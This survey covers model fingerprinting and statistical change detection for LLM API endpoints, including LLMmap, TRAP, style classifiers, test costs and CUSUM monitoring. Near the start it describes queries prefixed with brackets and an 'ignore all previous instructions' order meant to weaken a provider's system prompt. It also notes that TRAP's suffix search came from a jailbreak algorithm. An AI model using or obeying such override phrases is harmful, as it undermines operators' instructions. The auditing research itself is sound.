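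| Query | What it draws on |
|---|---|
| Who created you? * | The model's account of itself |
| How do you build a bomb? | The wording of refusals |
| How large is your training dataset? | Invented or real facts about the model |
| True or false: is climate change a pressing issue? | Training on controversial subjects |
| What is your data cutoff date? | Invented or real facts about the model |
| Which LLM are you exactly? * | The model's account of itself |
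| A greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish | Handling of odd input |
| Is 9/11 real? * | Training on controversial subjects |

The three queries with an asterisk begin with a string of brackets and an order to ignore all previous instructions, which weakens the influence of the provider's system prompt. Adding this order to one query raised accuracy by 4%. The bomb question doesn't need it, because a model's refusals depend little on the system prompt.

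To interpret the answers, LLMmap first uses a ready-made embedding model to turn each text into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small neural network then combines the eight queries and answers into one list of 384 numbers, and a final layer picks one of the 42 models. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on answers from every model in 75 random configurations, which varied the temperature and the system prompt and sometimes added retrieved documents or an instruction to reason step by step. The final test used system prompts that had not appeared in training.

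With all eight queries, the classifier identified the right model 95.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random guessing. Three queries were enough to reach 90% accuracy. The 42 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, all from 2024 or earlier. Accuracy was lowest for Llama-3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because the classifier confused it with fine-tuned versions of the same model.

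The eight queries are public, so a provider that wants to hide its model can intercept them. In a simulated defense that replaced refusals and answers mentioning a model or developer, accuracy fell by more than half, but it recovered when the researchers switched to other kinds of query. A provider that bills for an expensive model and serves a cheap one could do better by sending the eight queries to the expensive one. Everyday prompts would make this harder. LLMmap also reached 90% accuracy with sets of up to 30 random requests, such as recommending a movie or comparing a hybrid with an electric car.

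### The open-set problem

A classifier trained on 42 models can only output one of those 42. If the endpoint serves a newer model, such as GPT-6 Astra, the classifier will return the older model that the new one most resembles. This is called the open-set problem, and it gets worse as more models are released.

A second version of LLMmap drops the final layer and keeps the 384 numbers as the model's signature. Training makes the signatures of one model similar across configurations and different from those of other models. To identify an endpoint, the auditor computes its signature and finds the closest match in a database. The auditor can add a new model without retraining by sending it the eight queries in several configurations and storing the average signature.

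| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier, 42 known models | 95% |
| Signatures, same 42 models | 91% |
| Signatures, model in the database but left out of training | 81% |
| Signatures, ten further models added after training | 82% |
| Deciding whether the database contains the model at all | 82% |

The last task is the open-set problem: deciding whether the model matches any stored signature at all. A fixed limit on the distance to the closest match proved unreliable, because typical distances differ between models. Pasquini and colleagues instead trained a second classifier on six statistics of the distances to all the stored signatures, including the minimum, mean and variance.

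The method was tested on an even mix of known and unknown models, so its warnings would be less reliable where unknown models are rarer. If its error rate is the same for known and unknown models, and 100 of 1,000 endpoints serve an unknown model, it will flag about 82 of those 100 but also about 160 of the other 900. Only about a third of its warnings will be right.

### Fingerprints that need the weights

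An auditor who only wants to know whether an endpoint serves one particular model does not need a list of alternatives, and so can avoid the open-set problem. Gubri and colleagues designed TRAP (targeted random adversarial prompt) for developers who suspect that an application is using a leaked model or breaking a license. The method builds a question to which only the suspected model is likely to give a specific answer.

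1. Choose a target at random, such as 314.
2. Start from a request for a random three-digit number and append a suffix of arbitrary tokens.
3. Change the suffix token by token to make the suspected model more and more likely to answer 314. The search algorithm, first developed to get around safety training, uses gradients and so requires the weights.
4. Send the finished prompt to the application and see whether it answers 314.

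At first the search produced suffixes that contained the target, written as "thirty-one" or as part of a Roman numeral, so any model could read it. The researchers therefore banned digits and number words.

A model's choice of "random" number is not a reliable fingerprint without a suffix. When Gubri and colleagues asked for four random digits, two sizes of the open model Vicuna and a version of another model, Guanaco, always answered 1234. Llama-2-13B-chat always gave a more distinctive answer, 4529, but under other system prompts it answered 4289 or 8273.

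In tests on models of the Llama 2 generation, TRAP used the suffix to identify the suspected model from a single answer more than 95% of the time, and wrongly flagged other models less than 0.2% of the time. Even this low false-alarm rate matters when few applications use the suspected model. If one in 100 applications uses it and the rates are exactly 95% and 0.2%, a positive result is correct 83% of the time. A second suffix with a different target would remove most of the remaining doubt if the two tests err independently.

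TRAP keeps working after minor changes to the model, whereas ESF (efficient sensitive fingerprinting), a 2025 method for detecting tampering, uses fingerprints that are supposed to stop matching when someone modifies the weights. In practice, ESF is therefore a change detector. Chauvin and colleagues describe it as selecting sensitive inputs by analyzing the model's penultimate layer, whose outputs the model uses to compute its logits. For closed models, only the developer can prepare either test.

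### Recognizing a writing style

LLMmap and TRAP depend on special queries, but a model can also be identified from its answers to ordinary prompts. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of several models to the same prompts. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 answers from each model to predict which model wrote an answer, and tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each.

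| Models to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 25% |
| Base versions of these four, without chat training | 87.3% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters | 59.8% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at five temperatures | 37.9% | 20% |

Much of the signal is in the choice of words, since shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the answers, so word choice isn't the only signal. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. On the four open chat models, accuracy fell only to 93.0% when the models were told to write at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they were told to use plain text without formatting.

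These figures are for single answers, but an auditor can collect many. The classifier correctly distinguished the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from the 32-billion one only 63.1% of the time. If its errors are independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 101 answers will be right 99.7% of the time. Similarly, a large sample might reveal a change of temperature, even though the classifier's accuracy on temperatures is low for single answers.

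The method needs thousands of answers from every candidate, and each new model version requires retraining. It also has the open-set problem, since the classifier must choose one of its five or four models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues' tool-choice test provides more recent evidence that models remain distinguishable, as it told apart nine OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

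Models can differ characteristically even in their numerical answers. *Machine individuality* (2026) splits each of ten models' word ratings on 14 scales into the part shared across models, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, its deviation specific to that word, and noise. The shared part accounted for 32.1% of the variation. A model's word-specific deviations on the other scales predicted its deviations on a given scale better than other models' deviations did. A list of word ratings might therefore serve as a compact fingerprint.

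### A map of distances

A classifier is of little use for identifying a model it wasn't trained on, but a distance measure can show which known models are close to it. Gao and colleagues used their Hamming MMD to measure the distances between 13 models, eight with open weights and five from OpenAI. They sampled 100 answers from each model to each of 25 Wikipedia prompts and compared the answers character by character.

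Models mostly clustered by family rather than by size, from which the researchers infer that training data matters more than scale. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were close together, but a preview version of GPT-4 was not close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that OpenAI had changed its data or training methods between them.

An unknown endpoint's nearest neighbors on such a map are a clue to its model family, but the distances can be too similar to identify the family. Llama-3 8B, for example, was 0.03 from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.04 from both Phi-3 mini and OLMo 7B, three models from different developers.

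### Tokenizers and hardware

Some clues identify part of the service rather than the model. Many APIs report how many tokens each prompt contained, because customers pay by the token. Different tokenizers split the same text differently, so an auditor can compare two endpoints' counts over many prompts. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) concludes that matching counts are good evidence that the endpoints share a tokenizer and wrap requests in the same way, but not that their models belong to the same family. It recommends that such studies fix their thresholds in advance, test them on untouched data, and report uninformative measurements separately from observed differences.

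Logprobs can reveal the hardware and software platform a model runs on, because each platform's rounding leaves a pattern in the last digits. Zhang and Foerster used this pattern to tell GPU types apart. The pattern is noise for an auditor trying to identify the model, but someone with access to the model could use it to check whether a provider uses the expensive GPU it advertises.

### When one model is made from another

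Each model discussed so far has one correct name, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the nine models in the extended TinyChange benchmark, arguably has two. DeepSeek started with the weights of a Qwen model and trained them on answers from its own R1. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation.

Sun and colleagues warn that models trained on synthetic text can inherit many idiosyncrasies of the model that generated it. A style classifier could then misidentify a distilled model as the original.

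Fine-tuning can instead make a model look unrelated to its parent. Pasquini and colleagues compared the signatures of five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original's. The closest was a version whose makers had removed its refusals, because its answers to most other questions stayed the same. The most distant was UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. Its refusals were worded differently, and its answers named OpenAI as its developer.

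*Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which proposes a competing method, used LLMmap to rank the possible parents of 22 derived models. The true parent came first in 5 cases and among the top three in 11. Identifying a model's parent is harder than recognizing its version, which is what LLMmap was built to do, but the result suggests that it may not reliably trace a fine-tuned model to its parent.

Whether a test should identify a fine-tuned Llama as Llama depends on what the test is for. A developer enforcing a license wants it identified as Llama, while a customer who paid for the original wants it reported as a different model.

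## How many queries does a small change require, and what do they cost?

For most of the tests described so far, halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of answers an auditor needs to detect it. An auditor can therefore afford to check for some changes every hour, others only once a month, and others not at all.

### The inverse-square rule

Suppose an update lowers an endpoint's accuracy on a benchmark from 80% to 78%. The auditor has $n$ independent answers from each version and compares the two shares of correct answers. Both shares are partly luck. The typical random error in their difference, called the standard error, is

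$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true accuracies. With 1,000 answers a side it is 1.8 percentage points, almost as large as the fall itself.

For a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor raises an alarm when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true difference $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because bad luck of more than 0.84 standard errors occurs only 20% of the time. So $\delta$ must be 2.80 standard errors, and solving for $n$ gives

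$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

For the fall from 80% to 78%, this is $7.85 \times 0.3316 / 0.02^2$, or about 6,500 answers from each version. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many answers.

| Accuracy falls from 80% to | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,100 |
| 78% | 6,500 |
| 79% | 25,600 |
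| 79.7% | 281,000 |

By the same formula, a test with 100 answers per side can reliably detect only falls of about 18 points or more. Published comparisons often ignore this limit. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing benchmark scores, reanalyzed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which fails if several questions concern the same text. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score, so the benchmark was only as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the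 standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. An auditor who plans a test using understated standard errors will collect too few answers.

### Asking both versions the same questions

Two versions of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If the auditor asks both versions the same questions and compares the results question by question, differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

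Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, do this with a test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the original model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the altered model gets right. They call these questions flips. The difference in accuracy over $N$ questions is $(b - c)/N$, so questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect it. If the two models are equally accurate, $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b + c$ tosses of a fair coin. With $b = 120$ and $c = 80$, the p-value is about 0.003.

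The standard error is now $\sqrt{p_{\text{flip}}/N}$, where $p_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of questions that flip, so the auditor needs

$$N = \frac{7.85\,p_{\text{flip}}}{\delta^2}$$

If 10% of questions flip, detecting the fall from 80% to 78% takes about 2,000 questions instead of 6,500. It takes about 1,000 if 5% flip and 3,900 if 20% do. A test that checks only for falls, like the one Kübler and colleagues use, needs about a fifth fewer questions.

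The smallest fall in accuracy they report detecting was 0.29 points over 20,282 questions, when they ran Llama-3.3 70B with an 8-bit KV cache. About 850 answers flipped between right and wrong, and about 60 more became wrong than became right (p = 0.025). By the formula, detecting such a fall with 80% power would require about 360,000 independent answers from each version of the model, or about 31,000 questions with the paired test.

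Kübler and colleagues say that their method can "confidently" attribute a 0.3% loss to real degradation, but their evidence is rather thin. With 20,282 questions, the test would detect a true fall of 0.29 points only about 65% of the time. They combined results across benchmarks in three ways and raised an alarm if any of the three p-values was below 5%, which only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 15%. For the model with the 0.3% loss, one of the three p-values was 0.076. For another version of the same model, which lost 0.20 points, all three were above 5%.

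Even when Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B twice with the same command at temperature 0, 1.3% of the questions flipped. With different serving software or hardware, up to 2.8% did. At higher temperatures, more questions flip and pairing saves fewer queries, which matters on endpoints where the auditor can't set the temperature.

An auditor who wants to know whether anything changed, rather than whether quality fell, can count the answers that flip between right and wrong. The accuracy score can miss these flips because gains and losses cancel. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B had no detectable loss of accuracy over 25,282 questions, but 8.7% of its answers flipped. By the formula for two proportions, distinguishing a flip rate of 8.7% from one of 2.8% takes about 240 questions in each comparison. Kübler and colleagues advise against judging degradation by flips, because harmless changes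 cause them too, so the auditor must first measure the ordinary flip rate by running the old version twice.

An auditor can save queries by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark from 12,032 questions to 6,807, which still contained 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by an 8-bit KV cache. With border inputs, the auditor goes much further and keeps only prompts where a small change to the model is likely to alter the answer.

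### More questions or more answers per question?

Under ordinary sampling, an auditor can ask 1,000 questions once or 100 questions ten times for about the same money. Miller's formula separates the two sources of random error:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $K$ is the number of answers each version gives to each question. The variance $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from question to question, while $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the randomness of each version's answers. Increasing $K$ reduces only the error due to this randomness.

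In Miller's example, with 198 questions, $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and both other variances at 1/6, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using the same 1,980 requests to ask 1,980 different questions would lower it to 4.2. New questions are therefore more useful than repeats if the auditor has enough of them. When the benchmark is fixed, repeats can still help a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers HumanEval, which has only 164 programming tasks. An unpaired comparison of two typical models on HumanEval can detect a difference of 11 points. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated answers alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

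These calculations treat the questions as a sample from a larger population, which is right if the auditor wants to say that the model has become worse at programming in general. A difference on the auditor's own prompts is enough to show that an endpoint has changed. In that case, the $\omega^2$ term drops out, and repeating the same prompts is no longer wasteful.

The Hamming MMD test requires repeated answers to each prompt because it compares only answers to the same prompt. With one answer per prompt from each side, neither sample would contain any pairs to compare. If the total number of answers is fixed and all prompts are equally sensitive to the change, the random error in the MMD estimate grows with the square root of the number of prompts. A single prompt would then be best, since 25 prompts would give five times the error.

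Prompts aren't equally sensitive, though, and the auditor doesn't know in advance which ones a change will affect. If a change affects one prompt in 25, an auditor who picks a single prompt will miss it 96% of the time. This risk is also a reason to use several border inputs instead of one.

### Too many possible answers to count

So far each answer has been either right or wrong. For a test that compares the answers themselves, the number of possible outcomes $d$ matters too. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions. By a standard result in statistics, the number of samples that the best possible test needs in the worst case is proportional to

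$$\max\left(\frac{d^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

With two outcomes and a small $\varepsilon$, the second term is larger, which gives the inverse-square rule again. If the auditor knows the reference distribution exactly, only the second term applies.

For one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 and a distance of 0.1, the expression is about 55,000, leaving out the constant of proportionality. For 50-token answers to 25 prompts, $d$ is more than $10^{256}$ and the expression is more than $10^{170}$. Real text is less varied. Gao and colleagues point out that a model usually gives significant probability to only a few tokens at each position. Even with three plausible tokens at each of 50 positions, though, there would be about $7 \times 10^{23}$ possible answers, and the auditor would need to sample more than $10^{15}$ answers.

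The Hamming kernel makes the problem manageable because it compares only how often each token appears at each position. The random error in the estimate then depends on the number of answers and the spread of similarity scores, not on the number of possible texts.

No choice of kernel can reduce the number of answers needed in the worst case. If a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ is spread evenly over $d$ answers, the one-hot MMD is $4\varepsilon^2/d$, which is far too small to detect when $d$ is large. The Hamming test succeeds with 250 answers from each side because quantization, watermarks and fine-tuning usually shift the token frequencies at each position.

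### When only some requests are changed

A provider may send only some requests to a new version, or a fault may affect only some servers. If a share $f$ of requests goes to a changed model with distribution $Q$ and the rest go to the original with distribution $P$, the endpoint's distribution is $(1-f)P + fQ$. Its average features are then a fraction $f$ of the way from $P$'s to $Q$'s. Gao and colleagues define the MMD as the squared distance between average features, so the endpoint's MMD from $P$ is $f^2$ times what it would be if every request went to the changed model.

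When nothing has changed, the random error in the MMD estimate is roughly proportional to $1/N$, because each average is off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the estimate is a squared distance. To keep the same power, the auditor therefore needs $1/f^2$ times as many answers.

| Share of requests changed | Squared distance, relative to full rollout | Answers needed, relative to full rollout | Answers a side, if full rollout takes 250 |
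|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 250 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 16% | 0.0256 | 39 | 9,800 |
| 0.8% | 0.000064 | 15,600 | 3.9 million |

Chauvin and colleagues note that the infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If a Hamming test costs $1 when a change affects every request, reaching the same power costs $39 when the change affects 16% of requests and about $15,600 when it affects 0.8%.

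Border inputs also lose their advantage when only some requests reach the changed model. Suppose an endpoint answers a tied prompt "Yes" half the time, and the changed model always answers "Yes". A full rollout is obvious after a few draws. If only 16% of requests reach the changed model, the share of "Yes" answers rises to 58%, and the auditor needs about 600 draws from each side. If only 0.8% do, the share rises to 50.4%, and the auditor needs about 245,000 draws from each side.

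The auditor needs fewer requests than this rule implies if the changed model gives answers that the original never would, such as text in the wrong language. One such answer may be enough, and the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing one within about $3/f$ requests, which is 18 requests when $f$ is 16% and 373 when it is 0.8%. Logprobs can help in a similar way. If an update moves a token's logprob by much more than its usual fluctuation, each request that reaches the changed model stands out. Averaging, as logprob tracking does, dilutes this signal, so it makes sense to check the individual logprob lists for outliers as well.

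### What a year of monitoring costs

APIs charge separately for input and output tokens. The yearly cost of monitoring one endpoint is

$$C = 8{,}760 \times r \times \frac{t_{\text{in}}c_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}c_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, $r$ is the number of requests per hour, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens per request, and $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per million tokens.

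Chauvin and colleagues published yearly costs for hourly monitoring of GPT-4.1, which they priced at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Their token counts are for a complete test with 20 responses to each prompt, ten from each side. The Hamming test, for example, uses 29,000 input and 20,000 output tokens for 500 responses. This costs $0.33 per test, so hourly testing would cost about $2,860 a year. The published figure is $146, about a twentieth of that, so it must be based on one response per prompt per hour.

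The table reconstructs all three figures on this assumption and adds the cost of B3IT from the later paper. B3IT's inputs are assumed to be as long as the prompt "x". The last column shows the cost of collecting a complete new sample every hour, with ten responses per prompt for the first three methods and three for B3IT.

| Method | Requests per hour | Tokens per request (in / out) | Calculated cost | Published cost | New sample every hour |
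|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice questions | 100 | 105 / 5 | $328 | $332 | $3,320 |
| Hamming MMD test | 25 | 58 / 40 | $143 | $146 | $1,460 |
| Logprob tracking | 1 | 1.4 / 1 | $0.14 | $0.14 | $1.40 |
| B3IT | 15 | 1.4 / 1 | $2.13 | $2.20 | $2.20 |

B3IT costs about 1.6 times as much as logprob tracking when both methods collect a complete sample every hour. The published figures differ by a factor of 16 because B3IT's is for a complete sample of 15 answers every hour, while logprob tracking's is for one response an hour. At that rate, logprob tracking takes ten hours to collect its sample of ten. If the endpoint changes partway through, the sample mixes old and new responses, which dilutes the change just as a partial rollout does.

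Most endpoints are cheaper than GPT-4.1. Those that Chauvin and colleagues monitored with B3IT charged an average of $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. They put the average cost of hourly monitoring at $0.52 per endpoint per year, and the initial search for border inputs at less than half a cent. At these prices, with 1.4 input tokens per request, the formula gives $0.23 per year, probably because it leaves out the tokens that the chat template adds to each prompt, which APIs also count. For other models, the auditor can put their current prices into the formula.

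Benchmarks cost far more. DailyBench, which Jacob Phillips started in 2025, ran a version of the HELM Lite benchmark on five models four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days because of the expense. That is $0.25 per run, so hourly runs on a single model would cost about $2,200 a year.

How often the auditor runs a test therefore matters more than what one test costs. At the prices and question lengths in the table, 6,500 multiple-choice answers, enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78%, cost about $2.40. Running this test once a month is easily affordable, but running it every hour costs about $21,000 a year.

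### Minimum outputs and reasoning tokens

The cheapest methods rely on single-token outputs, which some APIs don't allow. When OpenAI set the minimum output limit for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter at 16 tokens, a request that used all 16 became about 12 times as expensive. At that rate, logprob tracking would cost $1.70 a year instead of $0.14, and B3IT about $26 instead of $2.20. The Hamming test would cost the same as before because its answers already use about 40 tokens each.

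Reasoning models cost more to test because providers usually charge for the reasoning as output. For endpoints that always reason, Chauvin and colleagues doubled the reasoning budget from 1 token, up to a limit of 2,048, until the endpoint returned text. Three endpoints serving Qwen3-32B needed a budget of 256 tokens. If every request used all 256 at GPT-4.1 prices, B3IT would cost about $400 a year, more than the Hamming test costs on a model that doesn't reason.

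### A cheap alarm and a larger test

An auditor can run a cheap test every hour and a more expensive one only after an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues suggest logprob tracking as the first test, and B3IT would work too. The first test should be sensitive to any change. The second can use more data to check something more useful, such as whether the model has become less accurate.

For example, suppose the auditor runs B3IT hourly on five evenly tied prompts and raises an alarm if at least four of them return the same token three times. With a false-alarm rate of 1.6% per check, an unchanged endpoint will cause about 140 alarms a year. Following up each alarm with 2,000 paired multiple-choice questions costs about $105 a year, while running that test every hour would cost about $6,600. If the second test has a 5% false-alarm rate, it will wrongly confirm about seven of the 140 alarms.

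The auditor has to collect the old version's answers to those 2,000 questions before the alarm, because the old version may be gone afterward. This costs about $0.75, and the auditor must repeat it after every confirmed change.

A two-stage test also can't detect a change that its first stage misses. Three draws per prompt have little chance of revealing a fault that affects 16% of requests, so the larger test would rarely run when it was needed. An auditor who worries about partial rollouts can also run a large test on a fixed schedule. A Hamming test with 9,800 new answers costs about $6.40 at GPT-4.1 prices, or about $330 a year for weekly tests.

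## How does a monitor decide when a change has happened?

An auditor who tests an unchanged endpoint every hour at the 5% level should expect about 438 false alarms a year, or one for every 20 of the 8,760 tests. For the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored with logprob tracking, the total would be about 83,000. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* warns that under continuous monitoring, even small false-positive rates produce frequent alerts, until people start ignoring them.

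The Bonferroni correction would divide 5% by 8,760, so that a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.0000057. The probability of any false alarm in a year is then at most 5%. For a comparison of two accuracies, the observed difference must be at least 4.54 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and keeping 80% power takes about 3.7 times as many answers per test. A permutation test on ten logprob lists per side could never raise an alarm, because its lowest possible p-value is about 0.00001. The test would need at least 11 lists per side and more than 175,000 shuffles.

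The correction also treats each hour separately. If a small change produced a p-value of 0.01 every hour for a week, no single test would come close to the threshold, although an unchanged endpoint would almost never produce such a run. A better monitor has to accumulate evidence across hours.

### Rules that compare windows

Every hour, the logprob tracking study computed a statistic $S$, the average gap between the tokens' mean logprobs in the latest 24 responses and in the 24 before them. It reported a change if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values and also above 1.0. The first condition prevents false alarms on endpoints whose logprobs always fluctuate a lot, and the second filters out small shifts.

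The 100 values have to come from before the change. No value in a set of 100 can be more than 10 standard deviations above the set's mean, so an auditor who included the latest value could never raise an alarm.

After a sudden change, $S$ rises over the 24 hours it takes the newer window to fill with changed responses. If the change moves the logprobs by 2 on average, $S$ passes 1.0 after about 12 hours. If it moves them by less than 1, $S$ normally never reaches 1.0. A shift of 1 multiplies or divides a token's probability by 2.7, whereas the drop from 36.8% to 33.3% in the earlier example gave an $S$ of only 0.10. The field rule therefore loses much of the sensitivity that logprob tracking showed on TinyChange. Its false-alarm rate is also unknown, because Chauvin and colleagues had no record of when the endpoints had really changed.

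With B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues sampled each endpoint once a day and counted a change only if the average total variation distance from the reference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. A three-day fault therefore doesn't count, and confirming any change takes at least four days. The 0.5 threshold is also rather high. If an update breaks every two-way tie and leaves each prompt with the more likely of its two original tokens, the average distance ends up just below 0.5, and the rule misses the change.

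### Stability Monitor

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Jonah Leshin and colleagues describe Stability Monitor, a system they built that compares each new sample with a fixed baseline instead of the previous day's sample. It usually takes a sample every few hours by sending 800 short requests spread over a fixed set of prompts. It keeps only the first token of each answer and uses a fixed embedding to turn that token into a vector, a list of numbers. For reasoning models, it skips the reasoning and uses the first token of the final answer.

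It then measures the energy distance between the baseline vectors and the new ones for each prompt:

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X - Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X - X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y - Y'\|$$

Here $X$, $X'$, $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws, the first two from the baseline and the last two from the endpoint today, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. The formula compares the average distance between the two samples with the average distances within them. It has the same structure as the MMD, with distances in place of similarities and the signs reversed. Under mild conditions, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

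Suppose a prompt has two possible first tokens, A and B, whose vectors are 1 apart. If A's share moves from $p$ to $q$, the formula reduces to $2(p - q)^2$. A move from 50% to 90% gives 0.32, and a move from 50% to 55% gives 0.005. If the vectors were 0.1 apart, both results would be a tenth as large, so a shift between tokens with similar vectors gives a smaller result.

The system adds up the distances over all prompts and gets a p-value by shuffling the answers to each prompt between the baseline and the new sample. It combines the p-values collected since the baseline using e-values, which are measures of evidence that an auditor can accumulate and check at any time. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, the system reports a change and makes the latest sample the new baseline.

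Leshin and colleagues tested the system hourly on a model they hosted themselves and altered in five ways. It reported four of the changes at the next sample: a swap from Qwen to Llama, a newer version of Qwen, different serving software, and 8-bit weights on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fifth change, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 samples, or 14,400 requests, to detect, which shows why accumulating evidence across samples helps.

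The monitor raised no false alarms, but it took too few samples before each change to distinguish a false-alarm rate of one a year from one a week.

### The cumulative sum

CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, accumulates evidence by a rule simple enough to work out by hand. It assumes that the auditor knows the distribution of the readings before the change, $f_0$, and after it, $f_1$. Each reading $x$ adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running sum:

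$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

The log-likelihood ratio is positive if the reading is more probable after the change than before it. Suppose an endpoint answers a tied prompt "Yes" half the time, and the auditor wants to know when that share rises to 90%. Each "Yes" adds $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$ to the sum, and each "No" adds $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. Before the change, the sum falls by an average of 0.51 per reading. After it, the sum rises by an average of $0.9 \times 0.59 - 0.1 \times 1.61 = 0.37$.

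The average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$:

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x) \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

It measures how much evidence of the change one reading provides on average, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

A plain running sum would be useless after a long quiet period. After a year of hourly readings without a change, it would be around −4,500, and after a change it would need some 500 days to climb back to zero. Page's procedure therefore resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative:

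$$W_n = \max\big(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\big)$$

| Reading | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum $W_n$ | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 2.35 | 0.74 |

The monitor raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. To choose $b$, the auditor first picks an average run length, the expected time to a false alarm if nothing ever changes. If $f_0$ still holds, $e^{\ell(x)}$ averages exactly 1 (here $0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1$), so a sum starting from zero reaches $b$ before its next reset with probability at most $e^{-b}$. Each attempt uses at least one reading, so the average run length is at least $e^b$ readings, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows. For one false alarm a year with hourly readings, $b = \ln 8{,}760 = 9.08$ is enough. Starting from zero, it takes 16 "Yes" answers in a row to reach this threshold,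 and each "No" along the way adds nearly three more.

The time to a false alarm varies widely around its average. Its distribution is approximately exponential, according to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*. If a monitor has an average run length of one year, an unchanged endpoint therefore has an 8% chance of triggering a false alarm in the first month and a 63% chance within the year.

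### How long detection takes

After a change, the sum has to climb to $b$ at an average rate of $D$ per reading, so

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{D}$$

In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that as the required average run length grows, CUSUM's average delay in the worst case approaches the best possible for any procedure that meets the requirement. The worst case combines the least favorable change date with the least favorable readings before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes this result. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), reports that later researchers proved a slight modification of CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same criterion.

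Lorden's formula is only a first approximation, and for small changes it is too pessimistic. The threshold $\ln(\text{average run length})$ guarantees the run length but usually overshoots it. When each reading moves the sum only slightly, a more exact calculation is possible. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives a general formula for sums that move continuously, and for classical CUSUM with threshold $h$ it reduces to

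$$\text{run length} = \frac{e^h - h - 1}{D}, \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{D}.$$

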